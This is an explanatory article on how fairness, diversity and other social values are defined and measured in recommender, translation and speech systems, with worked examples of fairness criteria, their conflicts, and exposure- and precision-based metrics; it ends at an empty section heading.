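# How fairness and other social values are defined and measured in recommendation, translation and speech systems

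## What does it mean for a system already in daily use to match social values?

Recommender systems, machine translation and automatic speech recognition are among the most widely used applications of machine learning. A recommender chooses which posts, films, songs or products a person sees and in what order. A translation system converts text or speech from one language into another, and a speech recogniser turns speech into written text. Yao (2026) reports in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that more than a billion people a month ask Google for translations, totalling around a trillion words.

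Recommendation, translation and speech systems have so many users that even a slight bias in their behaviour affects a great many people. Researchers and regulators therefore ask whether these systems treat people fairly and do them any good. These questions are about values, which are much broader than what the systems learn to do by default.

### What each system learns to do

A recommender relies on records of people's past behaviour. When someone opens an app, a fast first step narrows everything available to a few hundred items, and a slower model then predicts how that person would respond to each. On most large platforms, the prediction is based roughly on how similar users engaged with similar posts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Engagement means recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies and time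 spent. By default, then, a recommender learns to predict engagement, or star ratings on services that collect them. Its predictions are not very accurate for any one person, since users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that most platforms recommend to them, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much more accurate across millions of people.

The predictions still have to become a ranking. The documentation that X (2026) released with the code of its "For You" feed describes a model that estimates the probability of fifteen actions, from liking a post to blocking its author, and a formula that adds them up:

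$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Likes and shares carry positive weights $w_i$; blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.1% of a block, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B provokes more argument, with chances of 4%, 5% and 0.4%, so it scores 0.04 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.34 and ranks first. If an engineer cuts the weight of a reply to 2, A scores 0.07 and B scores −0.06. The order flips with the same predictions because the engineer has changed the judgement of what a reply is worth.

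Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have started to take over the prediction step. X borrowed the architecture of its ranking model from the language model Grok-1 and dropped the hand-made signals that engineers used to supply. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranker built on a language model that reads a member's viewing history as text. Its final training stage used about one-fortieth as many labelled examples as the existing ranker needed. In a four-week trial on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, it still beat the existing ranker by 0.006% on the company's core measure, a tiny difference but statistically significant with so many members. YouTube, Spotify and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have also built recommenders on language models.

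Outsiders can now learn less from X's code about how it selects posts. Wiedemann, in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, considers the release less transparent than it looks. Earlier versions openly included preferences for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner, but a trained model now controls the selection.

A translation system learns from pairs of texts, an original and a human translation, and by default it learns to reproduce the human translation. Google's first system, in 2006, relied on counts of how often words and short phrases occur. Neural networks replaced it in 2016, and Google now uses its Gemini language models. With language models, training relies less on human translations as the target. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google's translation researchers trained an open model on a mix of human translations and translations by Gemini. For each Gemini example,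 they generated 128 candidates and used an automatic quality score to pick the best. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and based the rewards largely on automatic scores that need no human translation for comparison.

One reason to move away from using human translations as the example is that experts do not always rate them above machine ones. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, compared expert ratings of human and machine translations from WMT, the field's main annual competition. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. However, an automatic score is only a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. Professional translators who marked errors in ten language pairs confirmed most of TranslateGemma's gains over its base model, but found it worse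 from Japanese into English because it mistranslated names.

Speech recognisers learn in much the same way, from recordings paired with transcripts. The software describes short slices of the audio in numbers, and a neural network learns to turn the series of numbers into the transcript. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Whisper, which learned from 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts that were not guaranteed to be accurate. Training still treats the transcript as correct, including any choices its writer made about hesitations or dialect.

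Newer speech recognisers pass the processed sound to a large language model, which writes the transcript, drawing on learned patterns in what people usually say. Other products output speech instead of text. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* presents a 2026 model that recognises more than 70 languages and produces translated speech while the speaker is still talking, keeping the speaker's intonation and pacing.

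### Values, and whose they are

Clicks, reference translations and transcripts do not directly measure fairness or well-being. Asking whether a system matches such values first requires a definition of a value. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses one from design research, in which a value is "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Philosophers usually mean something more demanding. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes value in the philosophical sense as what ought to be promoted in the world, such as autonomy, justice or care.

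People can widely share a view that is hard to justify. Gabriel and Ghazavi mention, for example, an online experiment that collected millions of people's intuitions about self-driving cars in emergencies. Respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status people. A designer who copied what people consider important would copy that preference too.

Value alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour fits the values it ought to serve. Part of the task is normative, because somebody has to choose those values and defend the choice. The rest is technical work to build the values into the system and check the result. In the invented example above, estimating the chance of a reply is technical, while deciding what a reply is worth is normative, even if an engineer settles it with an experiment.

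Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that no technology can be neutral about values once enough people use it. This would include a recommender that an engineer might call neutral because it just gives people what they click on. Technologies shape the options people choose from, making some outcomes more likely and others less likely or impossible. A widely used technology therefore shifts the balance of outcomes, whatever one's theory of what is ultimately valuable. This can happen without anyone intending it, but it is sometimes deliberate, as when Atlanta's planners routed a motorway to separate white neighbourhoods from Black ones.

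Even a chronological feed is not neutral in this sense, because it favours whoever posts most often. Designers therefore cannot defend a ranking by saying they made no choice, though this argument does not establish which ranking they should adopt.

Gabriel and Ghazavi use the term *social value misalignment* for a system that fails a requirement such as fairness, or otherwise departs from what society wants of it. Their examples include language software that linked occupations to gender stereotypes, and facial analysis that worked less well for women and for people who are not white. Such software may be misaligned in this sense even while doing exactly what its operator asked for.

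Gabriel and Ghazavi object to the usual picture of alignment, in which one machine serves one person and the only question is whether it follows that person's instructions, intentions or preferences. Any of these can be misinformed or unethical, and a widely used system also affects people who never gave it an instruction. For example, a reader may be content with a machine translation that garbled the writer's words, while the writer never finds out. Reasonable people also hold different moral views, and Gabriel and Ghazavi doubt that evidence and argument alone will bring them to agree on one theory. They conclude that AI systems should embody principles that the people affected would widely endorse, which is much harder than satisfying a user.

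### What changes once a system is in use

Much writing on alignment concerns machines that do not exist yet, whereas a system already in service has an operator with a business to run. Companies tune social media feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure attention that they can sell to advertisers, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A subscription service has different incentives. Li and colleagues give the aim of Netflix's ranker as long-term "member utility", which they describe as a proxy for both satisfaction and retention. Satisfaction is in the member's interest, while retention is in the company's, and although the two often go together, no one can tell from a single number when they don't.

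Stray and colleagues count the platform as only one of several parties, alongside users, content producers and people who do not use the system, and each may want something different from the same ranking. Values can also conflict for a single user. Suppose a recommender can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and that person asks for dieting videos. Showing the videos would respect the person's control over what they see but could harm their well-being.

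Deployment provides evidence that a laboratory lacks. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves records of more than half a million videos. But the system helps to produce that evidence. People pay more attention to posts at the top of a feed, so whether they click on a post depends partly on where the software put it. In translation, the difficulty is missing feedback, because a user who cannot read the original is in no position to complain about an error.

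Once a system is in daily use, people can also observe its harms instead of predicting them. In 2018 Facebook introduced a score meant to favour posts from friends and family. The following year the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material.

Effects like these are hard to find by inspecting a model on its own. In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) argue for judging the whole arrangement of software, people and institutions, which they call a sociotechnical system. In one of their cases, researchers gave child welfare caseworkers a tool to flag high-risk reports. The tool was more accurate than the existing practice, but the caseworkers overrode it more often than was justified, so its greater accuracy did not guarantee better decisions.

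Suppose police software sends officers where past records show most crime. Officers find more crime where they patrol, the new records go back into the software, and it sends still more officers to the same places. In simulations, an algorithm that looks fair by itself can produce a runaway loop like this, after which an offender's chance of being caught depends on the neighbourhood. A recommender that learns from clicks on posts it selected has the same structure.

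The argument for studying whole systems is stronger than the evidence for it. The researchers in the child-welfare case had not yet explained the overrides, and the policing loop comes from simulation. Osoba and colleagues also admit that studies of whole systems, including their own, often end up using the map of the system only to choose individual algorithms to audit. Still, looking at the whole system is useful in practice because it allows remedies outside the model. An institution can add oversight or compensate people wronged by an imperfect algorithm.

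Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, say that the phrase "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. The discussion so far has assumed that it does. Smart and colleagues read 94 much-cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. In place of values, 82% used preferences, typically a rater's choice between two chatbot answers, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant.

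The exact percentages deserve some caution. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the papers are also about language models, not recommenders or speech. But the substitution they describe is familiar from recommenders, where clicks stand in for preferences and preferences for values. When a company calls its system "value-aligned", people learn very little unless it also names the value, who holds it and how it measured the fit.

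### Basic definitions of fairness

Researchers have worked out such definitions in most detail for fairness, which concerns how benefits and harms fall on different people. *Group fairness* means comparable treatment or results, on average, for groups such as women and men. *Individual fairness* means treating similar individuals similarly, though some researchers use the term more loosely for equal results across all individuals. Companies also apply the word to products. One business objective of Netflix's ranker is "exposure fairness across content types", which means a balance between films, games, podcasts and so on.

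Three criteria for fairness between groups come up repeatedly, and they often conflict. For example, software might score job applicants and forward those above a threshold to an employer.

- *Demographic parity* holds if the software forwards the same share of applicants from every group.
- *Equal error rates* hold if it wrongly rejects the same share of suitable applicants in every group, and wrongly forwards the same share of unsuitable ones.
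- *Predictive parity* holds if, among the applicants it forwards, the same share turns out to be suitable in every group; some researchers also use the name for a related criterion, calibration, under which applicants with the same score are suitable equally often, whatever their group.

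## How does a value such as fairness become a number?

Before anyone can check one of these criteria, someone has to define fairness as a formula. Social scientists have long faced the same problem, because intelligence, democracy and social class are also hard to observe directly. They use measurement theory, a body of methods for turning an idea into a number and testing whether the number measures that idea.

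Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought measurement methods from the social sciences to research on fair algorithms. They contrast height, which a ruler can measure, with socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers have to infer it from income, wealth, education and occupation. Social scientists call an unobservable quality like this a *construct*. To operationalise it, they decide what to observe in its place and how to combine the observations. A researcher who uses income alone will underestimate the status of a wealthy artist who earns little. Even measuring height involves some choices, since sitting height may matter more than standing height for someone who uses a wheelchair.

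### From a word to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply measurement theory to generative AI, which produces text or images. They distinguish four levels:

- The *background concept* is everything that people mean by a word.
- The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition for one purpose, down to the things a tester would observe.
- The *instruments* are the procedures that yield scores, such as instructions for annotators, a classifier or a rule for adding up counts.
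- The *measurements* are the scores, which people then use, for instance to decide whether a system is fit for a purpose.

The worked example is measuring text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". To narrow it, a tester might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then list patterns that researchers treat as demeaning, such as likening a group to animals, objects or a disease. The tester also has to define how to combine the patterns, in this case by adding up how many times each occurs. The tester then chooses who does the counting. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups have experience of such language, and crowdworkers probably cost least. Finally, the tester draws a sample of the system's outputs and applies the procedure.

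A separate written definition lets more people take part. A disabled person who has no way to inspect a classifier can still read the list of patterns and object that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often design a way to measure a concept without first defining it. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, relied on crowdworkers who had only a loose description of a stereotype, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation counts as one.

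Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, examined three measures of stereotyping. One counts words that set a group apart from a dominant group, a second compares how positive a text is when only the group changes, and a third averages emotion ratings of individual words. It is unclear how to compare their results, and none of the measures has a threshold for what is acceptable.

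Truong and colleagues propose a definition of unfairness with three blanks to fill in: the benefit or harm at stake, the factors that should make no difference to who receives it, and the factors that may justify a difference. Fairness then requires

$$F(b \mid s, d) = F(b \mid s', d)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the benefit $b$, $d$ stands for the factors that justify a difference, and $s$ and $s'$ are any two values of the factors that should not matter. In words, people who are alike in the relevant respects should have the same prospects, whatever their group. In the earlier hiring example, equal error rates treat being suitable for the job as a factor that justifies a difference. Demographic parity leaves that blank empty.

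### A library that wants to be diverse

Measurement theory applies equally to values other than fairness. Suppose a public library wants a "diverse" recommender and tests two systems on a reader who has borrowed crime, fantasy, history and travel books. System 1 recommends two books from each of those genres, one book of poetry and one of popular science. System 2 recommends four books of poetry, three of popular science and three crime novels. Small publishers produced four of System 1's ten books and one of System 2's. Choosing between systems like these is a common difficulty.

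| Measure of diversity | System 1 | System 2 | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of genres in the list | 6 | 3 | System 1 |
| Distance from past reading (books in genres new to the reader) | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | System 2 |
| Share of small publishers | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | System 1 |

The two systems rank in a different order depending on the measure, even though all the counts are correct. The number of genres reflects how much choice the list offers, while distance from past reading reflects how unfamiliar the books would be to the reader. The share of small publishers matters more to publishers than to readers. The library has to decide which of these it means by "diverse", and testing the systems on a thousand more readers would not settle that. Averaging the three measures would still require the library to choose their weights.

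Less obvious choices also affect the result. If a cataloguer splits the crime genre into detective stories and thrillers, the genre count for both systems could rise by one even though they recommend the same books.

### Reliability and validity

Even with a clear definition, the procedure for measuring it can be poor. Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking its *reliability*, meaning whether it gives the same result when nothing has changed, and its *construct validity*, the extent to which it captures the intended concept. They list seven kinds of validity and treat each as a matter of degree. The library's tester could ask a question for each:

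| Check | Question about the library's diversity score |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the same list receive the same score a month later? |
| Face validity | Do high-scoring lists look diverse to a librarian? |
| Content validity | Does the score cover everything the library means by diversity, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it roughly agree with a diversity measure that has already passed these checks? |
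| Discriminant validity | Does it actually track something else, such as how obscure the books are? |
| Predictive validity | Do readers who receive high-scoring lists go on to borrow more widely? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what librarians already know, for instance that lists made up only of bestsellers are less diverse? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to readers and publishers once the library uses the score? |

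To test content validity, researchers check whether people dispute the concept, whether the score uses the right inputs, and whether it combines them correctly. Predictive and hypothesis validity overlap, as Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge, and some researchers merge them.

Systems in use have failed these checks. Many American school districts score teachers by changes in their students' test results. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching is very unlikely to improve that much in a year, so the score looks unreliable. Another teacher received a low score despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents, so that score lacked convergent validity.

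A subtler failure occurred in American health care, where software selects patients for extra support. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted whose care would cost the most. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Past costs depend on access to care as well as on health, and Black patients' costs understated their needs. The software was therefore partly measuring access to care, a failure of discriminant validity. The usual test of accuracy could easily miss this, because accurate predictions of cost can still be poor estimates of need.

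### Sharing a word but disagreeing on its content

Some disagreements about fairness would remain even if every measurement were perfect. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described how this can happen. Two people who argue over whether a picture is in oils or tempera agree on what "painted in oils" means, so they can settle it by examining the paint. If they argue over whether the picture is a work of art, they may agree on every fact about it and still disagree. Gallie calls a concept *essentially contested* if its proper use inevitably involves endless argument about what that proper use is.

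Gallie imagined a sport, something like skittles, without points or referees, in which the team that plays best is the champion. One team specialises in speed, another in accuracy, another in swerve. Every group of supporters calls its own team the champions and can defend the claim, because good bowling involves all of these qualities and no one has fixed their order of importance. Gallie held that the supporters are having a real argument, and not just using "champions" to mean "fastest" in some cases and "straightest" in others, as long as they all look up to the same model of how to play and are trying to live up to it.

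Jacobs and Wallach consider fairness essentially contested, and their best-known example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS had predictive parity, meaning that among defendants rated high-risk, the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended. Both were right about the numbers, because ProPublica had compared error rates, which is a different measure of fairness.

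Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute disagreed about values. One side wanted mistakes to fall equally on both groups, and the other wanted a score to mean the same thing for everybody. People can't use either measurement to settle whether COMPAS is fair until they state which of these they mean by "fair". Presenting the dispute as mathematics also makes it harder for defendants to take part.

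However, part of the dispute is about evidence. COMPAS's developers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, since police sometimes arrest innocent people and many crimes lead to no arrest. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, both sides' figures are distorted.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

A hiring example makes it easier to see why COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 are qualified in group A but only 20 in group B. In both groups, the software forwards 80% of the qualified applicants to the employer (the true positive rate) and 20% of the unqualified ones (the false positive rate), so its error rates are equal across the groups.

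| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Qualified and forwarded | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and forwarded | 10 | 16 |
| Share of forwarded applicants who are qualified | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

Predictive parity fails badly, because group B has more unqualified applicants whom the software can wrongly forward. An employer who knew these figures would have reason to trust forwarded applicants from group A more than those from group B. Demographic parity also fails, since the software forwards 50% of group A and 32% of group B.

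Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links these quantities in any group:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, $p$ is the share of the group that is qualified (its *base rate*), and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of forwarded applicants who are qualified. For group B, the formula gives 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ, unless the software never forwards an unqualified applicant or never forwards a qualified one. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended by the developers' definition, so any cutoff that gave predictive parity had to give unequal error rates.

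*Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that software can have both equal true positive rates and predictive parity if its false positive rates are allowed to differ between groups. To reach a PPV of 80% in group B, the software would have to forward the same 16 qualified applicants but only 4 unqualified ones. Its false positive rate there would be 5%, so an unqualified applicant from A would be four times as likely to get through as one from B. The software would also need to predict more accurately for group B than before.

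Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, people who have the predicted outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not have it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The same limits apply to human decision-makers. Even perfect prediction would not bring demographic parity in the hiring example, because the software would forward half of group A and a fifth of group B.

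*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes requiring calibration of the scores but equal error rates only of the yes-or-no decisions based on them. This avoids the conflict between those two criteria, but Chouldechova's equation still applies to the decisions, so when base rates differ, predictive parity will fail unless the decisions are perfect.

The choice of fairness measure can depend on what the prediction is for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that triggers a second look. For detention, it favours equal false positive rates, because each false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. Calibration lets a doctor use a clinical score with one threshold for all patients.

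Adding more criteria does not solve the problem. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if two groups' data differ at all, then however many criteria a system satisfies, there is another that it violates. Each criterion compares the groups' averages on some quantity, and a finite number of comparisons can always miss a difference. For example, two groups can have the same average score but different spreads.

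The theorem counts any difference between the groups as a potential violation, including differences that nobody considers unfair. It rules out a finite checklist that would satisfy every possible critic, but people who agreed on which differences matter could still check those. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that, under standard assumptions about the data, adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the largest difference that could remain.

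### Does measuring a value distort it?

Critics of measurement worry that people will pursue the number and neglect the value, as happened with the teacher scores. Many school districts used these scores to decide who kept their jobs and which schools received resources. Jacobs and Wallach report that schools manipulated their scores and that the system encouraged teachers to teach to the test at the expense of a richer curriculum. Truong and colleagues see a similar risk with fairness benchmarks. Developers may optimise for the benchmark, and if its questions end up in the training data, it no longer measures how the system behaves in real use. The library could likewise raise its recommender's genre count by adding one poetry book to every list, even if nobody reads the poetry.

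However, a value can also be distorted when nobody measures it. Without a measure of what users value, a recommender uses the engagement that the company already records. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people may reply because they are angry or click just to find out what something is.

Milli and colleagues tried to measure value directly for notifications on Twitter. They assumed that nobody who valued a notification would press "See less often" on it. They combined this assumption with a model of how users' actions depend on one another and with three days of records. In their model, a 50% chance that a user valued a notification rose to 65% after a click and 93% after a reply.

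These figures also depended on the researchers' judgement. When they left out one connection in the model, the probability after a click was only 32%, as if clicking were a sign of dislike. They realised that users often open a notification before rejecting it, and adding that connection raised the figure to 65%. Their main evidence that the final figures are valid is that they match the researchers' expectations. This is weak evidence, because they had revised the model to fix figures that didn't match. They suggested comparing the results with surveys of what users value, but did not do so.

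The case for measuring a value is therefore strongest when a system will optimise something anyway. A librarian who picks books by hand may manage well without a diversity score. A poor measure can also be worse than none, because people may stop scrutinising a system once it is labelled "fair", as Jacobs and Wallach warn. Wallach and colleagues would demand stronger evidence of validity when the stakes are higher. By that standard, a rough score may be good enough to help a library look for problems, but not to decide whether a teacher keeps a job.

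## How is fairness calculated for a recommender system?

Unlike the hiring software in the previous section, which made a yes-or-no decision about each applicant, a recommender ranks items. The ranking affects both the people who see it and the people who provide the items, so the first step in calculating fairness is to decide whom the recommender should be fair to.

### Consumers, providers and subjects

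In *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017), Burke separated fairness to consumers, who receive the recommendations, from fairness to providers, whose items the system recommends. When a job seeker browses vacancies, the job seeker is a consumer and the employers are providers. When recruiters use a tool to find candidates, the job seeker is a provider. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) adds a third group, subjects, who are the people the items are about.

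The people affected by a recommender system have different claims to fair treatment. A listener on a music service wants good suggestions, or at least suggestions as good as other listeners get. But Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, describes an argument that paying users should get better recommendations than people who use a service for free. If that is right, a measure that rewards equal quality will give a lower score to a system that fairly favors paying users.

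A new artist on the same service needs listeners because royalties depend on plays, and few people will play a song that is never recommended. Job applicants also need to be seen, but for them fairness is mostly about how they rank relative to candidates with similar qualifications. Recruiters pay most attention to the top of a list, so an applicant's livelihood may depend on being ranked there.

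Subjects may never use the system. If an image search for "CEO" returns mostly white men, it reinforces a stereotype about everybody else. To be fair to subjects, each page of results should be balanced. Alternating between balanced and unbalanced pages might be acceptable for providers, whose exposure adds up over time, but it would mislead the people who saw the unbalanced pages.

Fairness to consumers can also depend on which items they see, separately from how much they like those items. American estate agents used to steer minority buyers towards a limited set of neighbourhoods. A property recommender could do the same and still have a satisfactory click rate, because people can only click on the listings it shows them.

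Most studies measure a recommender's fairness to only one group, such as listeners or artists on a music service, as Deldjoo and colleagues found in *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022). A good fairness score therefore usually doesn't cover the other group.

### How providers' exposure becomes a score

For providers, the usual starting point is exposure, which depends on how often an item appears and how high in the list. A common formula gives each appearance a weight that shrinks with rank, then adds up the weights over all users:

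$$E_i = \sum_u \frac{1}{\log_2(\text{rank}_{u,i} + 1)}$$

First place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. These weights are a convention, and some researchers instead weight every place equally or multiply the weight by a fixed number, such as 0.8, for each step down. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) mentions ways to find the real weights for a given service, such as tracking users' eyes or swapping items between positions and seeing how the clicks change.

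Next comes a formula for how unequal the exposures are. Rampisela's thesis analyses many of these, and three of the best known come from outside the field. Economists use the Gini index for inequality of income, engineers designed Jain's index for sharing capacity on computer networks, and entropy measures how evenly a quantity is spread. If $n$ items have exposures $E_1$ to $E_n$, sorted from smallest to largest, and $p_j$ is item $j$'s share of the total, then

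$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_j (2j - n - 1)\,E_j}{n \sum_j E_j} \qquad \text{Jain} = \frac{\left(\sum_j E_j\right)^2}{n \sum_j E_j^2} \qquad \text{Entropy} = -\sum_j p_j \log_n p_j$$

Perfect equality gives a Gini index of 0, but a Jain's index and an entropy of 1.

Suppose a service has four songs, A to D, and two users who each receive two of them. Every place in the list counts equally. If both users get A and B, the exposures are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Sorted from smallest to largest, they give a Gini index of (−3×0 − 1×0 + 1×2 + 3×2) / (4×4) = 0.5. Jain's index is 16 / (4×8) = 0.5, and entropy is also 0.5 if songs that nobody receives add nothing to the sum. If one user gets A and B and the other gets C and D, each song has an exposure of 1. The Gini index then falls to 0 and the other two scores rise to 1, so the second arrangement is perfectly fair by all three measures.

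With the logarithmic weights, the Gini index would be 0.56 for the first arrangement and 0.11 for the second. The second value does not reach 0 because one song in each list has to come second.

To compare groups of providers, a researcher adds up each group's exposure and compares the totals with a target. *A Unifying and General Account of Fairness Measurement in Recommender Systems*, by Amigó, Deldjoo and colleagues, lists the main targets. Suppose women recorded 30% of a service's songs. Parity would give women and men the same total exposure, while proportionality to size would give women 30% of the exposure. A third target gives each group exposure in proportion to its relevance, which is roughly how much listeners want to hear its songs.

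### Exposure in proportion to relevance

Equal exposure is sometimes a poor goal. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* gives the example of a pianist on a job site where recruiters are mainly looking for carpenters and electricians. Showing the pianist's profile as often as everyone else's would waste recruiters' time and probably do little for the pianist.

The traditional alternative is to put the most relevant items first, but this can turn tiny differences in relevance into large differences in exposure. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers searching would find that applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts all the men above all the women. With the logarithmic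 weights, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, or 45% less, although their average relevance is only about 4% lower. (Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30%, which seems to be the difference between the two averages, not the percentage by which the women fall short.)

Researchers introduced measures that account for relevance to detect this. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020), which describes a shared test for search systems, subtracts each group's share of relevance from its share of exposure. The women among the six applicants have 49% of the relevance and 35.5% of the exposure, so their share of exposure is 13.5 percentage points below their share of relevance.

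Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply the same principle to individuals. No single ranking can satisfy it, because two equally relevant people cannot share first place. They therefore add up attention and relevance over many rankings, so that someone who comes second today can come first tomorrow:

$$\text{unfairness} = \sum_i |A_i - R_i|$$

Here $A_i$ is the attention that person $i$ has accumulated, and $R_i$ is their accumulated relevance. Biega and colleagues would still give everyone equal attention in some cases, such as when the list shows election candidates, or when the relevance scores are probably biased and nobody knows how to correct them.

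Suppose both users in the four-song example like A and B, and neither likes C or D. A and B then have half of the relevance each. If both users get A and B, these songs also have half of the exposure each, so the unfairness is 0 when calculated with shares. If one user gets C and D instead, every song has a quarter of the exposure and the unfairness is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Taking relevance into account therefore makes the second arrangement unfair, although it was fair by the Gini index.

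Relevance-aware measures depend on the accuracy of the relevance scores. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) points out that these measures aim to give exposure to those who are worthy of it, but researchers have left worthiness undefined and often use relevance as a proxy. In the job example, the men's small lead in relevance could come entirely from 3% of employers being biased against women, and a measure that assumes the scores are accurate would count that bias as merit.

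### How users' satisfaction becomes a score

Researchers usually measure fairness to consumers by comparing how good the recommendations are for different people. They mostly estimate that quality from old records. They hide part of each user's history, have the recommender make a list from the rest, and check whether the hidden items appear in it.

*Precision* is the share of the list that the user turns out to like. It ignores order, so researchers often add *NDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for good items near the top:

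$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2^{r_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

Here $k$ is the length of the list and $r_i$ is the relevance of the item in position $i$, often 1 or 0. If a user likes only one song in a list of ten, precision is 0.1 wherever the song appears. NDCG is 1 if the song comes first and 0.5 if it comes third.

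Once each user has a score, the formulas for inequality between songs also work for inequality between users. The table shows this for the four-song example, again assuming that both users like only A and B.

| First user's list | Second user's list | Gini index for songs | Precision for each user | Gini index for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| A, B | C, D | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
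| A, C | B, D | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

The second row is fairer to songs than the first but less fair to users. The third row is equal for songs and for users, but its average precision is half that of the first. The conflict comes from the users' tastes. If the second user liked C and D instead, the lists in the second row would be the best for everybody.

The usual measure of group fairness is the gap between groups' average precision or NDCG. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports that female and older users got less accurate film and music recommendations.

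The gap in recommendation quality between groups can be small even when the gaps between individuals are large. Rampisela illustrated this with two groups of users, one of 11 people with an average NDCG of 0.546 and one of 901 people with an average of 0.471. The Gini index for the two averages was 0.037, which looks almost perfectly fair. Across all 912 individuals it was 0.446, because NDCG varied widely within the groups.

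In the stricter sense, individual fairness means treating similar people similarly, so calculating it also requires a measure of how similar users are. Rampisela proposes taking every pair of users, multiplying the gap in their NDCG by their similarity, and averaging the results. A gap between two people with nearly the same listening history then counts more than the same gap between two people with little in common.

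All these scores rely on the records, so a song the user never came across usually counts as one the user dislikes. Precision and NDCG therefore tend to understate how good a recommender is, probably more so if it suggests songs that earlier systems rarely showed.

### Where to build fairness in, and what it costs

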